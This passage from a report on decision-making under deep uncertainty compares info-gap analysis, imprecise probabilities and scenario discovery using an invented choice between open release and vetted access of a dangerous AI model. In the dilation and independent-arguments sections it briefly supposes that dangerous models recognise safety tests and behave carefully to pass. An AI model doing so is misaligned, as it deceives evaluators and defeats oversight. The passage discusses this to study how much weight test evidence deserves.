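Suppose the true q is 0.01, a hundred times the estimate, and L is 10 as expected. Open release then carries a 0.1 chance of catastrophe a year, ten times the tolerated level, while vetted access still carries 0.003. The robustness score did not reflect this risk, and at a limit of 0.005 the method would even have ranked open release first.

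Doubling the initial estimate of q is enough to reverse that recommendation. If the developer had started with 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the robustness of open release at 0.005 would have been 0.58, below the 0.67 of vetted access. The analysts in the previous section considered values of q from 0.00001 to 0.01 plausible. With that much uncertainty, the recommendation depends mostly on which estimate the analysts happened to choose.

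Sniedovich illustrates the same problem with an investor who divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the best estimates of the assets' returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first asset, with a robustness of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the most robust choice is an even split, with a robustness of 14.1. The most robust split depends on the estimates, so an investor with no good reason to prefer one pair of estimates has no good basis for choosing between the splits.

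He concludes that the method's supporters cannot claim both that the uncertainty is severe and that the neighbourhood of the estimate is the right place to look. If the estimate is good enough for its neighbourhood to matter, the uncertainty is not severe.

The dilemma doesn't fit many real decisions, because an estimate can be better than a guess and still not be good. A developer with several years of incident reports might know L to within a factor of two but have little idea of q. Info-gap analysis would then be informative about vetted access, which depends only on L, but much less informative about open release.

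### What the replies concede

Sniedovich wants analysts to examine the whole range of possible values, or at least a large sample from it. Ben-Haim replies that often nobody knows where the range ends. Scientists who disagree about climate models may be unable to say how large the models' errors could be, and ecologists may have the same problem when they predict how a new species will affect an ecosystem. Some quantities do have a known limit. For example, q is a share, so it can't exceed 1. But if every attempt could succeed, open release fails for any realistic number of attempts, and the analysis adds nothing to the obvious point that the worst imaginable case is terrible.

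This is a good reason not to rely on ordinary maximin, but it doesn't make the neighbourhood of the estimate representative of everything beyond it. Ben-Haim acknowledges that the robustness calculation "reveals nothing about how wrong the analyst in fact is". The reply also fails when the analysts do have a range. A study by Hall and colleagues compared info-gap analysis with RDM on climate policy. Its uncertain inputs had only 2,662 possible combinations, and Sniedovich objected that the researchers could have checked them all.

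Ben-Haim's direct answer to Sniedovich is that people need to know how much error a policy can survive, even if they don't know the actual error. They can have some confidence in a policy that survives enormous errors. If a small error makes it fail, they know they need a better estimate or a different policy.

The most useful thing info-gap analysis offers is a measure of how much error a policy can survive, and even a critic of its rankings can accept that measure. For example, open release can tolerate estimates of L and q that are both about three times too low, which gives the developer a specific claim to investigate. But Ben-Haim leaves it to the analyst to judge whether a factor of three is a lot.

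His own economic data show how hard the judgement can be. In the United States from 1961 to 1967, each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with inflation about 0.87 points lower. From 1980 to 1983 the figure was 3.34, nearly four times as large. An analyst in 1967 who thought it generous to allow for a factor of three would have allowed too little, even with an estimate based on seven years of good data.

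Estimates of how often AI safeguards fail can be even less stable. In tests by Angell and colleagues, rewording a single prompt often changed the risk from it by several orders of magnitude. These results suggest that a tolerance of three is not reassuring by itself, though they don't show that q could be wrong by as much.

Some users instead add an assumption about where the truth lies. In another of his 2011 reviews, Sniedovich quotes two papers co-written by the infrastructure researcher Jim Hall. Hall and Harvey (2009) assume that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. Hine and Hall (2010) assume that the true values cluster around the estimate to some unknown extent.

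If values farther from the estimate are less likely, it is reasonable to examine nearby values first. That assumption is often plausible, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that the method works without any view of likelihood. Sniedovich objects that the assumption appears nowhere in Ben-Haim's books on the method. Anyone who makes it has to defend it with evidence, and a person who can say that distant values are less likely is already partway to giving a range of probabilities.

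### Does more robustness mean better odds?

Ben-Haim's more ambitious reply is that the more robust policy is often also more likely to meet its requirement, even when nobody knows the probabilities. If so, a decision maker could maximise the chance of success without being able to calculate it.

In the simplest case, one of two options has a certain result. If that result is good enough, choosing it guarantees success. If it isn't, the other option can't have a lower chance of success. Either way, the decision maker can maximize the chance of success without knowing the uncertain option's odds.

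Ben-Haim proves the connection for two broader classes of problem. In one, the result depends on a single uncertain quantity and moves in only one direction as that quantity rises. In the other, the model is linear and its errors, after rescaling, follow the same probability distribution whichever policy the decision maker chooses. The decision maker doesn't have to know the distribution, but the info-gap model has to contain enough information to rescale the errors correctly.

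Outside these conditions, the policy with the higher robustness can also be the one more likely to exceed the limit. In the invented example, suppose L and q each have about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of three of their estimates, with independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Vetted access has a higher robustness than open release at the 0.01 limit, 2.33 against 2.16, but its probability of exceeding that limit is about 14%, compared with about 7% for open release.

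The two measures disagree because robustness is calculated from the case in which L and q are both at their worst. If the errors are independent, both will seldom be extreme at once. The robustness ranking would be a better guide if a new way of bypassing the safeguards tended to raise L and q together. To choose between the measures, the developer would need to know something about how the errors are related, which is the kind of knowledge info-gap analysis was meant to do without.

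Ben-Haim also points to evidence that foraging animals and financial markets follow robust strategies, and argues that competition would have eliminated these strategies if they worked poorly. This gives some support for robustness when similar decisions recur many times, but a developer deciding whether to irreversibly release a dangerous model does not get repeated trials.

### No estimate to start from

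A brief web search in December 2026 found no use of info-gap analysis for a decision about AI safety. Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy* page, which lists work on the method's theory, includes papers on voting, criminal trials and quantum mechanics but no title on AI safety. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally for applying methods for deep uncertainty to AI governance.

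The method would be easy to apply to a listed risk with a rough estimate, such as the number of attempts to misuse a model, but unlisted risks are harder. Ben-Haim counts undiscovered facts as info-gaps and stresses that nobody can predict what people will discover tomorrow. But the calculation needs a best estimate at the centre of its sets, and nobody has estimated the probability of a pathway they haven't thought of.

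Leaving a pathway out of the risk model has the same effect as estimating its probability at zero. The invented developer might overlook m, the yearly chance that fine-tuning by people who download the AI model leads to catastrophe. Open release would then keep its calculated robustness of 2.16 however large m really is. Adding m with an estimate of zero wouldn't help if errors are measured as multiples of the estimate, because any multiple of zero is zero.

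The analysts could instead let m grow by a fixed amount for each unit of the horizon h. At a limit of 0.01, the robustness of open release is 2.13 if m grows by 0.0001 per unit, 1.85 if it grows by 0.001, and 0.71 if it grows by 0.01. The result depends on a growth rate for which the developer has no evidence.

Analysts could instead treat the whole calculated risk as uncertain, so that the true chance could be up to (1 + h) times the calculated one. This would cover missing pathways without naming them. Open release would then have a robustness of 9 at the 0.01 limit, and vetted access would stay at 2.33. Open release scores so high because this method implicitly assumes that a policy's unlisted risk is proportional to its listed risk. The policy with the lowest calculated risk therefore gets the highest robustness, even if its calculated risk is low because the analysts missed something.

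Ecologists have faced a similar problem. Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010), in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*, asked when it makes sense to watch an ecosystem broadly for surprises instead of monitoring known threats. Sniedovich describes the paper as proposing info-gap analysis for unknown unknowns. Wintle and colleagues found that broad surveillance may be defensible if it is more likely than targeted monitoring to reveal unknown phenomena and if the expected benefits of discovery are substantially higher. Applying those conditions still requires judging how much there is to discover and what finding it would be worth.

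Info-gap reasoning can still show how much unlisted risk a policy leaves room for. If the limit on yearly risk is 0.01, the best estimates leave about 0.009 for unlisted risk under open release and 0.007 under vetted access. If L and q are both three times their estimates, the listed risk is 0.009 under either policy, which leaves 0.001, and the calculation does not show whether the unlisted risk is within that amount.

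## What changes when probabilities are given as ranges?

An imprecise probability expresses a belief as a set or range of probabilities instead of one number. Info-gap analysis needs a best estimate at the centre of its range, but an imprecise probability doesn't, so an assessor can leave room in it for risks they haven't listed. It is difficult to decide how much room to leave.

### What a range expresses

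Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second coin has never been tossed. Someone who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 0.5 for both. A range can show the difference in evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. The tested coin gets 0.5, and the untested coin gets the full range from 0 to 1.

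Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people's choices can depend on whether they know the odds. In his example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of odds fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. Both make sense for someone who thinks the chance of blue could be anything from zero to two-thirds and who prefers bets with known odds.

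The lowest probability the set gives an event is called its lower probability, and the highest is called its upper probability. The statistician Peter Walley interpreted them as prices for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for the bet. The upper probability is the least she would accept for selling it, and at prices in between she would neither buy nor sell.

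The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that one person can be as divided as a committee whose members each hold a different probability. The set of these probabilities contains more information than their range. For the untested coin, the probabilities of heads and tails each range from 0 to 1, but every committee member agrees that the two add up to 1.

Ranges also arise when nobody knows how two events are connected. In the event tree at the start of this report, two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred. If nobody knows whether their failures are independent, the chance that both fail could be anything from zero to one in a hundred. With ten attempts a year, the yearly chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from zero to about 0.1, instead of the 0.001 that results from assuming independence.

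### Choosing between two ranges

Suppose the invented developer is willing to say only that L, the number of dangerous attempts a year, is between 3 and 30, and that q, the share that gets past the safeguards under open release, is between 0.00003 and 0.001. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then

0.00009 to 0.03 under open release, and 0.0009 to 0.009 under vetted access.

In Walley's terms, the developer would pay at most $90 for a contract that returns $1 million if open release leads to a catastrophe within a year, and would sell the same contract for no less than $30,000.

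The whole probability range for vetted access is below the tolerated 0.01, but the probability for open release could be above or below that limit. Ranking the policies therefore requires an additional rule. Troffaes (2018) compares the main options in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*.

The worst-case expectation rule, also called Γ-maximin, chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. It compares 0.03 with 0.009 and picks vetted access. Ordinary maximin compares worst outcomes instead of worst expectations. It can't separate the two policies because a catastrophe is possible under both. An optimist who compared the best cases would pick open release.

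Interval dominance is a stricter test for rejecting an option. It rejects an option only if the best expected result in that option's range is worse than the worst in another option's range. The developer's two ranges overlap, so it rejects neither policy.

Maximality compares the options under each probability in the set and rejects one if some other option does better under all of them. Open release is safer when q is below 0.0003 and vetted access is safer when q is above it, so maximality again rejects neither. But the developer learns from the comparison that the ranking depends only on q, because L affects both policies equally.

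The two rules can give different results. If the developer could raise the bottom of the range for q to 0.0005, the range for open release would be 0.0015 to 0.03. That still overlaps with the range for vetted access, so interval dominance would keep both options. Maximality would rule out open release, because vetted access would be safer at every possible value of L and q.

Troffaes illustrates the rules with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%.

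| Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Expected payoff | Survives interval dominance? | Survives maximality? | Best at some probability in the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | No | No | No |
| 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4.10 | −0.30 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Yes | No | No |

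The worst-case rule picks the certain 2.35, even though at each probability in the range, some other bet has a higher expected payoff. This is because the rule judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff across the whole range.

As evidence narrows the range of probabilities, interval dominance and maximality leave fewer options. The worst-case rule usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance, when it becomes ordinary maximin. A developer who uses it will therefore usually get an answer even if she knows too little to justify one.

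Some AI researchers want AI agents to use the worst-case rule themselves. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple learning agent for situations in which none of its models matches the real world. In one test environment, its worst shortfall from the best possible result was smaller than that of standard agents. But the rule protects only against the worst model in the agent's set, and the real world could be worse.

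### Leaving room for a flawed analysis

The developer's ranges so far cover only doubt about L and q. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the possibility that the analysis itself is wrong. An expert who calculates a probability of disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that her argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

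Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance that an argument is wrong limits what a very small probability calculated from it can mean. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. If the argument behind such a figure has even a one in a million chance of being wrong, it makes no practical difference whether the figure is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁴⁰.

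Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a model error. The designers understood the underlying theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. As a result, the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

The formula can therefore hold unlisted risk. Let e be the probability that the analysis is flawed and p the highest chance of catastrophe if it is sound. If nothing is known about the flawed case, the chance of catastrophe in that case could be anything up to 1, so

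upper bound = (1 − e) × p + e.

The bound depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. If any missing pathway counts, e is close to 1 and the bound is useless, because Jackson and colleagues' experts concluded that every AI risk model covers only a narrow subset of the possibilities. It is more sensible to call an analysis sound if the true chance of catastrophe, including everything left out, is no higher than the analysis allows. A small omission then doesn't make the analysis flawed. But if the analysis of open release omits fine-tuning by people who download the model, and this adds a 0.05 chance of catastrophe a year, the analysis is flawed even if every figure in it is correct.

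| Chance of a flaw (e) | Upper bound, open release | Upper bound, vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 0.1% | 0.031 | just under 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.127 | 0.108 |

Vetted access stays within the limit of 0.01 only if e is below about 0.1%. Even a developer who is 99% sure of her analysis can't show that either policy is acceptable.

The policies rank in the same order in every row because a shared e raises both upper bounds and brings them closer together, but can't make them switch places. The size of e can therefore determine whether a policy is acceptable without helping to choose between policies.

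The value of e can affect the ranking only if it differs between the two options. If e is 1% for open release, it would have to be above 3.1% for vetted access to change the choice under the worst-case rule. It seems more likely that e is higher for open release, because analysts have to anticipate everything that strangers might do with the model.

It would also help if the developer could show that the yearly chance of catastrophe was at most 10% even if the analysis was flawed. With an e of 1%, vetted access would then barely meet the limit, at 0.0099. Ord and colleagues consider the chance of catastrophe under a flawed analysis the hardest term to estimate. In their illustration for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, they allow 1,000 expected deaths and assume a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. The chance of destroying the Earth if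 it is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they think assuming that without a substantial argument would be overly bold.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated chance is extremely small, almost any other value is higher. This reply is weaker for the invented developer, whose upper figure of 0.009 could easily be too pessimistic. The upper bound still holds, because it doesn't depend on which kind of flaw is more likely.

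### What climate experts could and couldn't bound

The best-known attempt to collect probability ranges for large, poorly understood dangers comes from climate science. For *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues asked experts about five possible changes: near-shutdown of the Atlantic circulation that carries heat north, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions in the Pacific.

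Fifty-two experts took part between October 2005 and April 2006, and 43 of them gave probabilities. Each chose the changes they knew about and considered whether three levels of warming between 2000 and 2200 would trigger them: below 2°C, 2 to 4°C, and above 4°C. A change counted as triggered if warming started it or made it inevitable, because an ice sheet can take many centuries to melt.

To reduce overconfidence, the experts worked up to numerical probabilities in steps. They first said whether triggering the change was more or less likely than not. They then rejected the verbal descriptions of likelihood that conflicted with their beliefs, and finally gave cautious lower and upper probabilities. The software checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

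Ranges also helped with a bias. Asking someone about a catastrophe can make it seem more likely, and a person who has to give one number may feel obliged to give more than zero. With a range, experts could set the lower probability at zero and the upper one above it. They set the lower probability at zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high.

The researchers combined the ranges given by the experts who had the most relevant knowledge, and allowed for the effect of one change on another. They also let each expert's weight vary widely, because they had no good way to tell whose judgement was better.

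| Warming by 2200 | Lower bound on triggering at least one change | The same with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 to 4°C | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Above 4°C | 0.56 | 0.69 |

One economic assessment from that period put the chance of losing a quarter of world output at 1.2% for 2.5°C of warming and 6.8% for 6°C. Triggering a tipping point is not the same as losing that much output, but the comparison made it harder to dismiss tipping points as unlikely.

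The upper bounds were almost useless because all but one were about 1. The exception was a bound of 0.86 for low warming and equal weights. A third of the experts' individual ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and combining events makes upper bounds even looser. If nobody knows how several events are related, the chance of at least one can be as high as the sum of their separate chances, so five events with upper probabilities of 0.2 each give a combined upper bound of 1.

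So Kriegler and colleagues obtained a floor, not the ceiling that a risk threshold requires, and it covers only the changes on the questionnaire.

Ranges can easily get lost when results are passed on. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release about the study, *The odds of tipping* (2009), put the chance at one in six for 2 to 4°C of warming without mentioning that this was a cautious minimum. Later research has also reused the same few surveys. Lam and Majszak (2022) point out that papers on interacting tipping points very often cite this study or its companion. Papers that rely on the same 43 people are not independent assessments.

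### What if the range is too wide to decide anything?

If the range for every option runs from 0 to 1, interval dominance rules out none of them. Some philosophers see this paralysis as a sign that the theory is faulty. Its defenders answer that a person with no evidence has no grounds for a preference, and that a theory of belief should be able to represent this.

That is a fair defence of the theory, but a developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Ranges are most useful when they are too wide to rank the options but narrow enough to show what evidence would rank them. The hypothetical developer knows that testing whether q is above 0.0003 could show which policy is safer.

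Arbitrary end points are a more serious practical problem. A person who can't justify 0.001 as a single estimate may be no better able to justify it as the top of a range. In the invented example, vetted access meets the limit because L's range ends at 30. If it ended at 34, the upper bound would be 0.0102 and the policy would fail. Giving each end point its own range only creates the same problem for the new end points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends stopping at one level of ranges because each further level makes the beliefs harder to work with.

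Data can sometimes set the end points of a range. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps every probability that explains similar past cases almost as well as the best-fitting one. The range is wider when there is less data near the new case. If a system has had no failures in n trials, for example, keeping every failure rate that gives this record at least a 5% chance produces a range from 0 to about 3/n, the same as the rule of three. Somebody still has to choose the 5% cutoff. The program also assigns probabilities only to a fixed list of outcomes, so an outcome missing from the list has no range.

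### Can evidence make a range wider?

In ordinary statistics, people expect evidence to reduce uncertainty. With sets of probabilities it can do the opposite, which is called dilation.

The philosopher Roger White gives an example with a fair coin and a claim about which an observer knows nothing. Someone who knows whether the claim is true paints over the coin so that nobody else can tell heads from tails. He then writes the claim on the heads side if it is true and on the tails side if it is false, and writes the opposite claim on the other side. Before he tosses the coin, the observer's probability for heads is 0.5. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Her probability for heads now equals her probability for the claim, which ranges from 0 to 1. It would have widened in the same way if the opposite claim had landed facing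 up.

White objects that she knew in advance her range would widen whatever she saw, so she should have had the wide range from the start. Defenders reply that the toss is relevant to anyone who gives the claim a probability above or below 50%, and her set contains many such probabilities. The two possible results also leave her with different sets of probabilities, even though the range for heads is the same either way.

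Something similar could happen in AI testing. Suppose that 10% of models of a certain type are dangerous and that acceptable ones pass a safety test 80% of the time. Dangerous models might pass only 20% of the time, or 95% of the time if they recognise the test and behave carefully. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is between 2.7% and 11.7%. After a failure, it is between 2.7% and 31%. Either result turns a precise 10% into a range that includes 10%. This is correct, because a test of unknown quality is weak evidence.

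### Ignorance that evidence can't remove

If the probability that a model is dangerous starts as a range from 0 to 1, any evidence short of proof leaves the range unchanged, a problem known as belief inertia. The range includes a prior probability of 1, which no red-team result will lower.

Walley accepted this inertia as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and noted that a range slightly narrower than 0 to 1 can lead to reasonable conclusions. Bradley (2022) likewise argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

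The starting range still matters. In the earlier hypothetical example, each failed expert red-team campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. Three independent failures would reduce an upper probability of 99% to 12%, but would reduce 99.99% only to 93%. An assessor who wants to learn from tests has to exclude the most extreme opinions first, and she can't use the tests to decide which opinions are too extreme.

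### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people should have sharp probabilities, meaning single numbers. He imagined someone offered two bets on the same event, one after the other. In a version with an untested coin, the first bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

A person whose probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1 gives each bet an expected value between −$10 and $15. If they apply the worst-case rule to one bet at a time, they refuse both and give up the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Elga argued that no sensible rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets.

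In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler disputed Elga's argument, and he and others identified a rule that does forbid refusing both bets. Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele instead defended rules that allow a person to refuse both bets without requiring it. They also warned that the stricter rule leads to strange choices in other cases.

The example is a good reason to judge connected decisions together in risk assessment. Together, the two bets pay at least $5, so the worst-case rule accepts them. Judging decisions together is harder when a developer doesn't know what the next one will be. But a developer who made up a precise q to avoid Elga's problem would only hide the uncertainty about the coin and would be no safer.

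### Where could the chance of a flaw come from?

The upper bound for vetted access depends mostly on e, so an AI safety case that used the formula would need evidence for the value of e. There seems to be no published error rate for AI safety cases, and the available substitutes come from other fields.

Ord and colleagues start with retraction rates. Biomedical journals retracted about 0.006% of papers, but in one statistical model, the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so e is probably at least this high. That range is already at or above the 0.1% maximum for the hypothetical developer.

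Another way to estimate e, the chance that an argument contains an error, is to count its steps. A safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York used about 30 steps to put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, e would be about 0.3%. Keeping e below 0.1% in an argument of that length would require an error rate below about 1 in 30,000 per step. Ord and colleagues think an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is reasonable for a simple calculation, partly because hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

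The collider argument was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe the Earth's destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

A track record would be better evidence. By the rule of three, showing that e is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 comparable safety cases that had all turned out to be sound. Showing that it is below 1% would still take about 300. AI developers have far fewer, and a case may be unsound even if nobody has found a flaw in it yet. Reviewers who work through a defeater checklist can reduce e, but they can't tell from the number of flaws they find how many are left.

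Independent arguments are the most promising way to lower e. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis gave three reasons not to fear black holes. Several theories predict that they would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge. If charged black holes were dangerous, the ones made by cosmic rays would already have done damage. If both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

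If two arguments each have a 3% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.09%, just low enough for the invented developer. If nobody knows how the flaws are related, that chance could be as high as 3%, in which case the second argument would add nothing. Arguments for the safety of an AI model may well share a weakness. For example, capability tests, red teaming and measurements of the model's refusals could all mislead if the model detects that it is being tested.

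Assessors can also check an analysis against more common events, as Ord and colleagues suggest. If a developer's risk model predicts 50 minor misuse incidents a year and 400 occur, assessors have good reason to doubt its figure for catastrophes. A correct prediction of minor incidents is weaker evidence that the catastrophe figure is right, because catastrophes may happen in other ways.

AI providers may know more about the weaknesses of their analyses than they tell regulators. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study rules that use this private knowledge. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results, so a provider that expects to do badly has a reason to stay out. They prove that such a rule can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if any random mixture of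 non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant. Otherwise a provider could pass by switching at random between two non-compliant models. The incentive depends on what the provider knows, so one that is unaware that fine-tuning could make its model dangerous would still pay the fee and enter.

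## Do the three methods recommend the same policy?

In the invented example, all three methods support vetted access at a tolerated yearly chance of 0.01, even though the developer's best estimates favour open release.

| Approach | Open release | Vetted access | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates only | 0.001 a year | 0.003 a year | Open release |
| Scenario discovery, counting failures | Fails in 33% of futures | Fails in 24% | Vetted access |
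| Info-gap analysis | Robustness of 2.16 | Robustness of 2.33 | Vetted access |
| Imprecise probabilities | 0.00009 to 0.03 a year | 0.0009 to 0.009 a year | Vetted access under the worst-case expectation rule, neither under interval dominance or maximality |

This agreement is fragile. A narrower sampled range for q reverses the scenario discovery result, and a limit of 0.005 reverses the info-gap one. The worst-case expectation rule would also recommend open release if the range for q in the last row ended below 0.0003 instead of at 0.001.

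### Emissions and a climate threshold

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied RDM and info-gap analysis to the same choice between greenhouse gas emissions paths. Lempert had helped develop RDM, and Hall had published work that used info-gap analysis.

In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) used a modified version of DICE, a simple model of the world economy and climate that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In their version, if greenhouse gases pass a critical concentration, the Atlantic circulation shuts down for good and the world loses a share of its economic output from then on. Nobody knows the critical concentration or the size of the loss. Some climate models suggest that warming barely affects the circulation,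 so the researchers added a variable that switches the threshold on or off.

According to Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, a 2011 draft of the comparison tested four emission strategies in 2,662 futures, each combining four uncertain inputs. Hall and colleagues found that the two methods produced similar but not identical recommendations.

They also identified differences between the methods that could produce such disagreements. One is that RDM analysts begin with a policy, whereas info-gap analysts begin with a best estimate.

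The methods also treat gains and losses differently. Info-gap analysts measure them separately, as opportuneness and robustness. RDM analysts often measure regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result any available policy would have had in the same future, so a missed gain counts as a loss.

The methods handle partial knowledge of probabilities differently. An RDM analyst can test each policy under many probability distributions, while an info-gap analyst can treat one distribution as the best estimate and ask how wrong it could be.

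This study is only modest evidence that the methods agree in general. It covers one problem, and even very different methods would sometimes pick the same strategy when there are only four. Sniedovich also complained that the draft did not specify how the model scored each strategy, so he could not check the results.

Two methods can recommend the same policy only if each recommends one. The draft described both as ways to inform a judgement, not to rank options strictly. Sniedovich objected that Ben-Haim's books clearly tell readers to choose the most robust option. The draft's description fits RDM better. Helgeson observes that applied methods for deep uncertainty often lack a recognisable rule for choosing, because they are mainly meant to help people set up the decision well. In the invented example, scenario discovery favours vetted access only after somebody decides to count failures.

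### How many animals should customs test?

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) compares info-gap analysis, imprecise probabilities and ordinary Bayesian statistics on a problem small enough to solve completely. A herd of 250 animals arrives at customs, and officials must decide how many to test for a dangerous disease. Testing m animals costs 1,000 × (m − 1)² in an artificial unit, so ten tests cost 81,000. If a test is positive, officials destroy the herd at a cost of 100,000. If a herd with at least one infected animal passes, the cost is 10 million.

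The main uncertainty is the infection rate, the chance that any one animal is infected. A Bayesian who expected an average rate of 0.0016, with a particular spread, would test ten animals and expect a cost of about 3 million. An info-gap analyst who set a cost limit of 3 million would also test ten, because this keeps the expected cost within the limit for any infection rate up to 0.00148, a wider range than any other number of tests allows.

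An analyst using imprecise probabilities could consider every distribution over infection rates between 0 and 0.00148. Maximality would then allow any number of tests from one to ten. One test is best if the disease is almost absent, and ten is best if the infection rate is at the top of the range.

Troffaes and Gosling were not surprised that the Bayesian answer matched, since the inputs they chose for it were about equally pessimistic. They also proved a deeper link between the other two methods, which holds well beyond this example. An info-gap choice is usually also the choice that the worst-case expectation rule would make for some set of probabilities.

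As the horizon of uncertainty grows, the worst-case cost of each policy rises until it passes the limit. The most robust policy is the last to reach the limit. At the horizon where it does, every less robust policy has already exceeded the limit, so the most robust policy has the lowest worst-case cost and the worst-case expectation rule selects it too.

The proof requires the lowest worst-case cost to equal the limit at the chosen horizon and to rise as soon as the horizon grows further. If costs jump, two policies can cross the limit at the same horizon and tie on robustness, even though one has a lower worst-case cost at every horizon. If costs stay flat, two policies can tie under the worst-case rule, even though one would stay safe under much larger errors. Troffaes and Gosling think a reasonable person would follow the worst-case rule when costs jump and info-gap analysis when they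 stay flat.

The invented example meets both conditions. At a limit of 0.01, vetted access is the more robust policy, and its worst case reaches the limit when L and q can each be wrong by a factor of 3.33. At that factor, the worst case is 0.01 under vetted access and 0.0111 under open release, so the worst-case rule also picks vetted access. At a limit of 0.005, open release is more robust, and its worst case reaches the limit at a factor of 2.24. At that factor, the worst case is 0.005 under open release and 0.0067 under vetted access, so both methods pick open release.

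Info-gap analysis and the worst-case rule are therefore much more alike than one would expect from their separate literatures. An info-gap analyst chooses a limit, which determines the set of errors that matters, while an analyst using imprecise probabilities chooses the set directly. If they disagree about the release policy, it is because the set determined by the limit differs from the one chosen directly.

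This also helps explain why the developer with the stricter limit ended up with the less predictable policy. Lowering the limit from 0.01 to 0.005 shrinks the errors that decide the ranking from a factor of 3.33 to 2.24. But a developer's tolerance for catastrophe does not affect how wrong her estimate of q might be. If she has evidence about the likely size of the error, she would do better to set the range from that evidence and then check whether each policy meets her limit.

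Troffaes and Gosling also proved that, under similar conditions, maximality doesn't rule out info-gap choices. In the herd example, the info-gap choices for limits up to 3 million all fall within the range from one to ten tests, so info-gap analysis can be a quick way to find options worth keeping. Their theorems don't cover scenario discovery.

### Five measures of robustness

Analysts who share a model, a set of futures and a list of policies can still disagree about which policy is most robust, because they can measure robustness differently. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, draw on work by McPhail and colleagues and by Giuliani and Castelletti to explain how the measures differ. Some use a policy's own results, while others compare them with the results of the alternatives. Measures also differ in how much weight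 they give to extreme futures and in how they combine results, for example by taking an average or a spread.

The table uses the invented example to show how much this matters. Across its futures, L ranges from 1 to 100 and q from 0.00001 to 0.001, both sampled evenly on logarithmic scales.

| Measure | Open release | Vetted access | More robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
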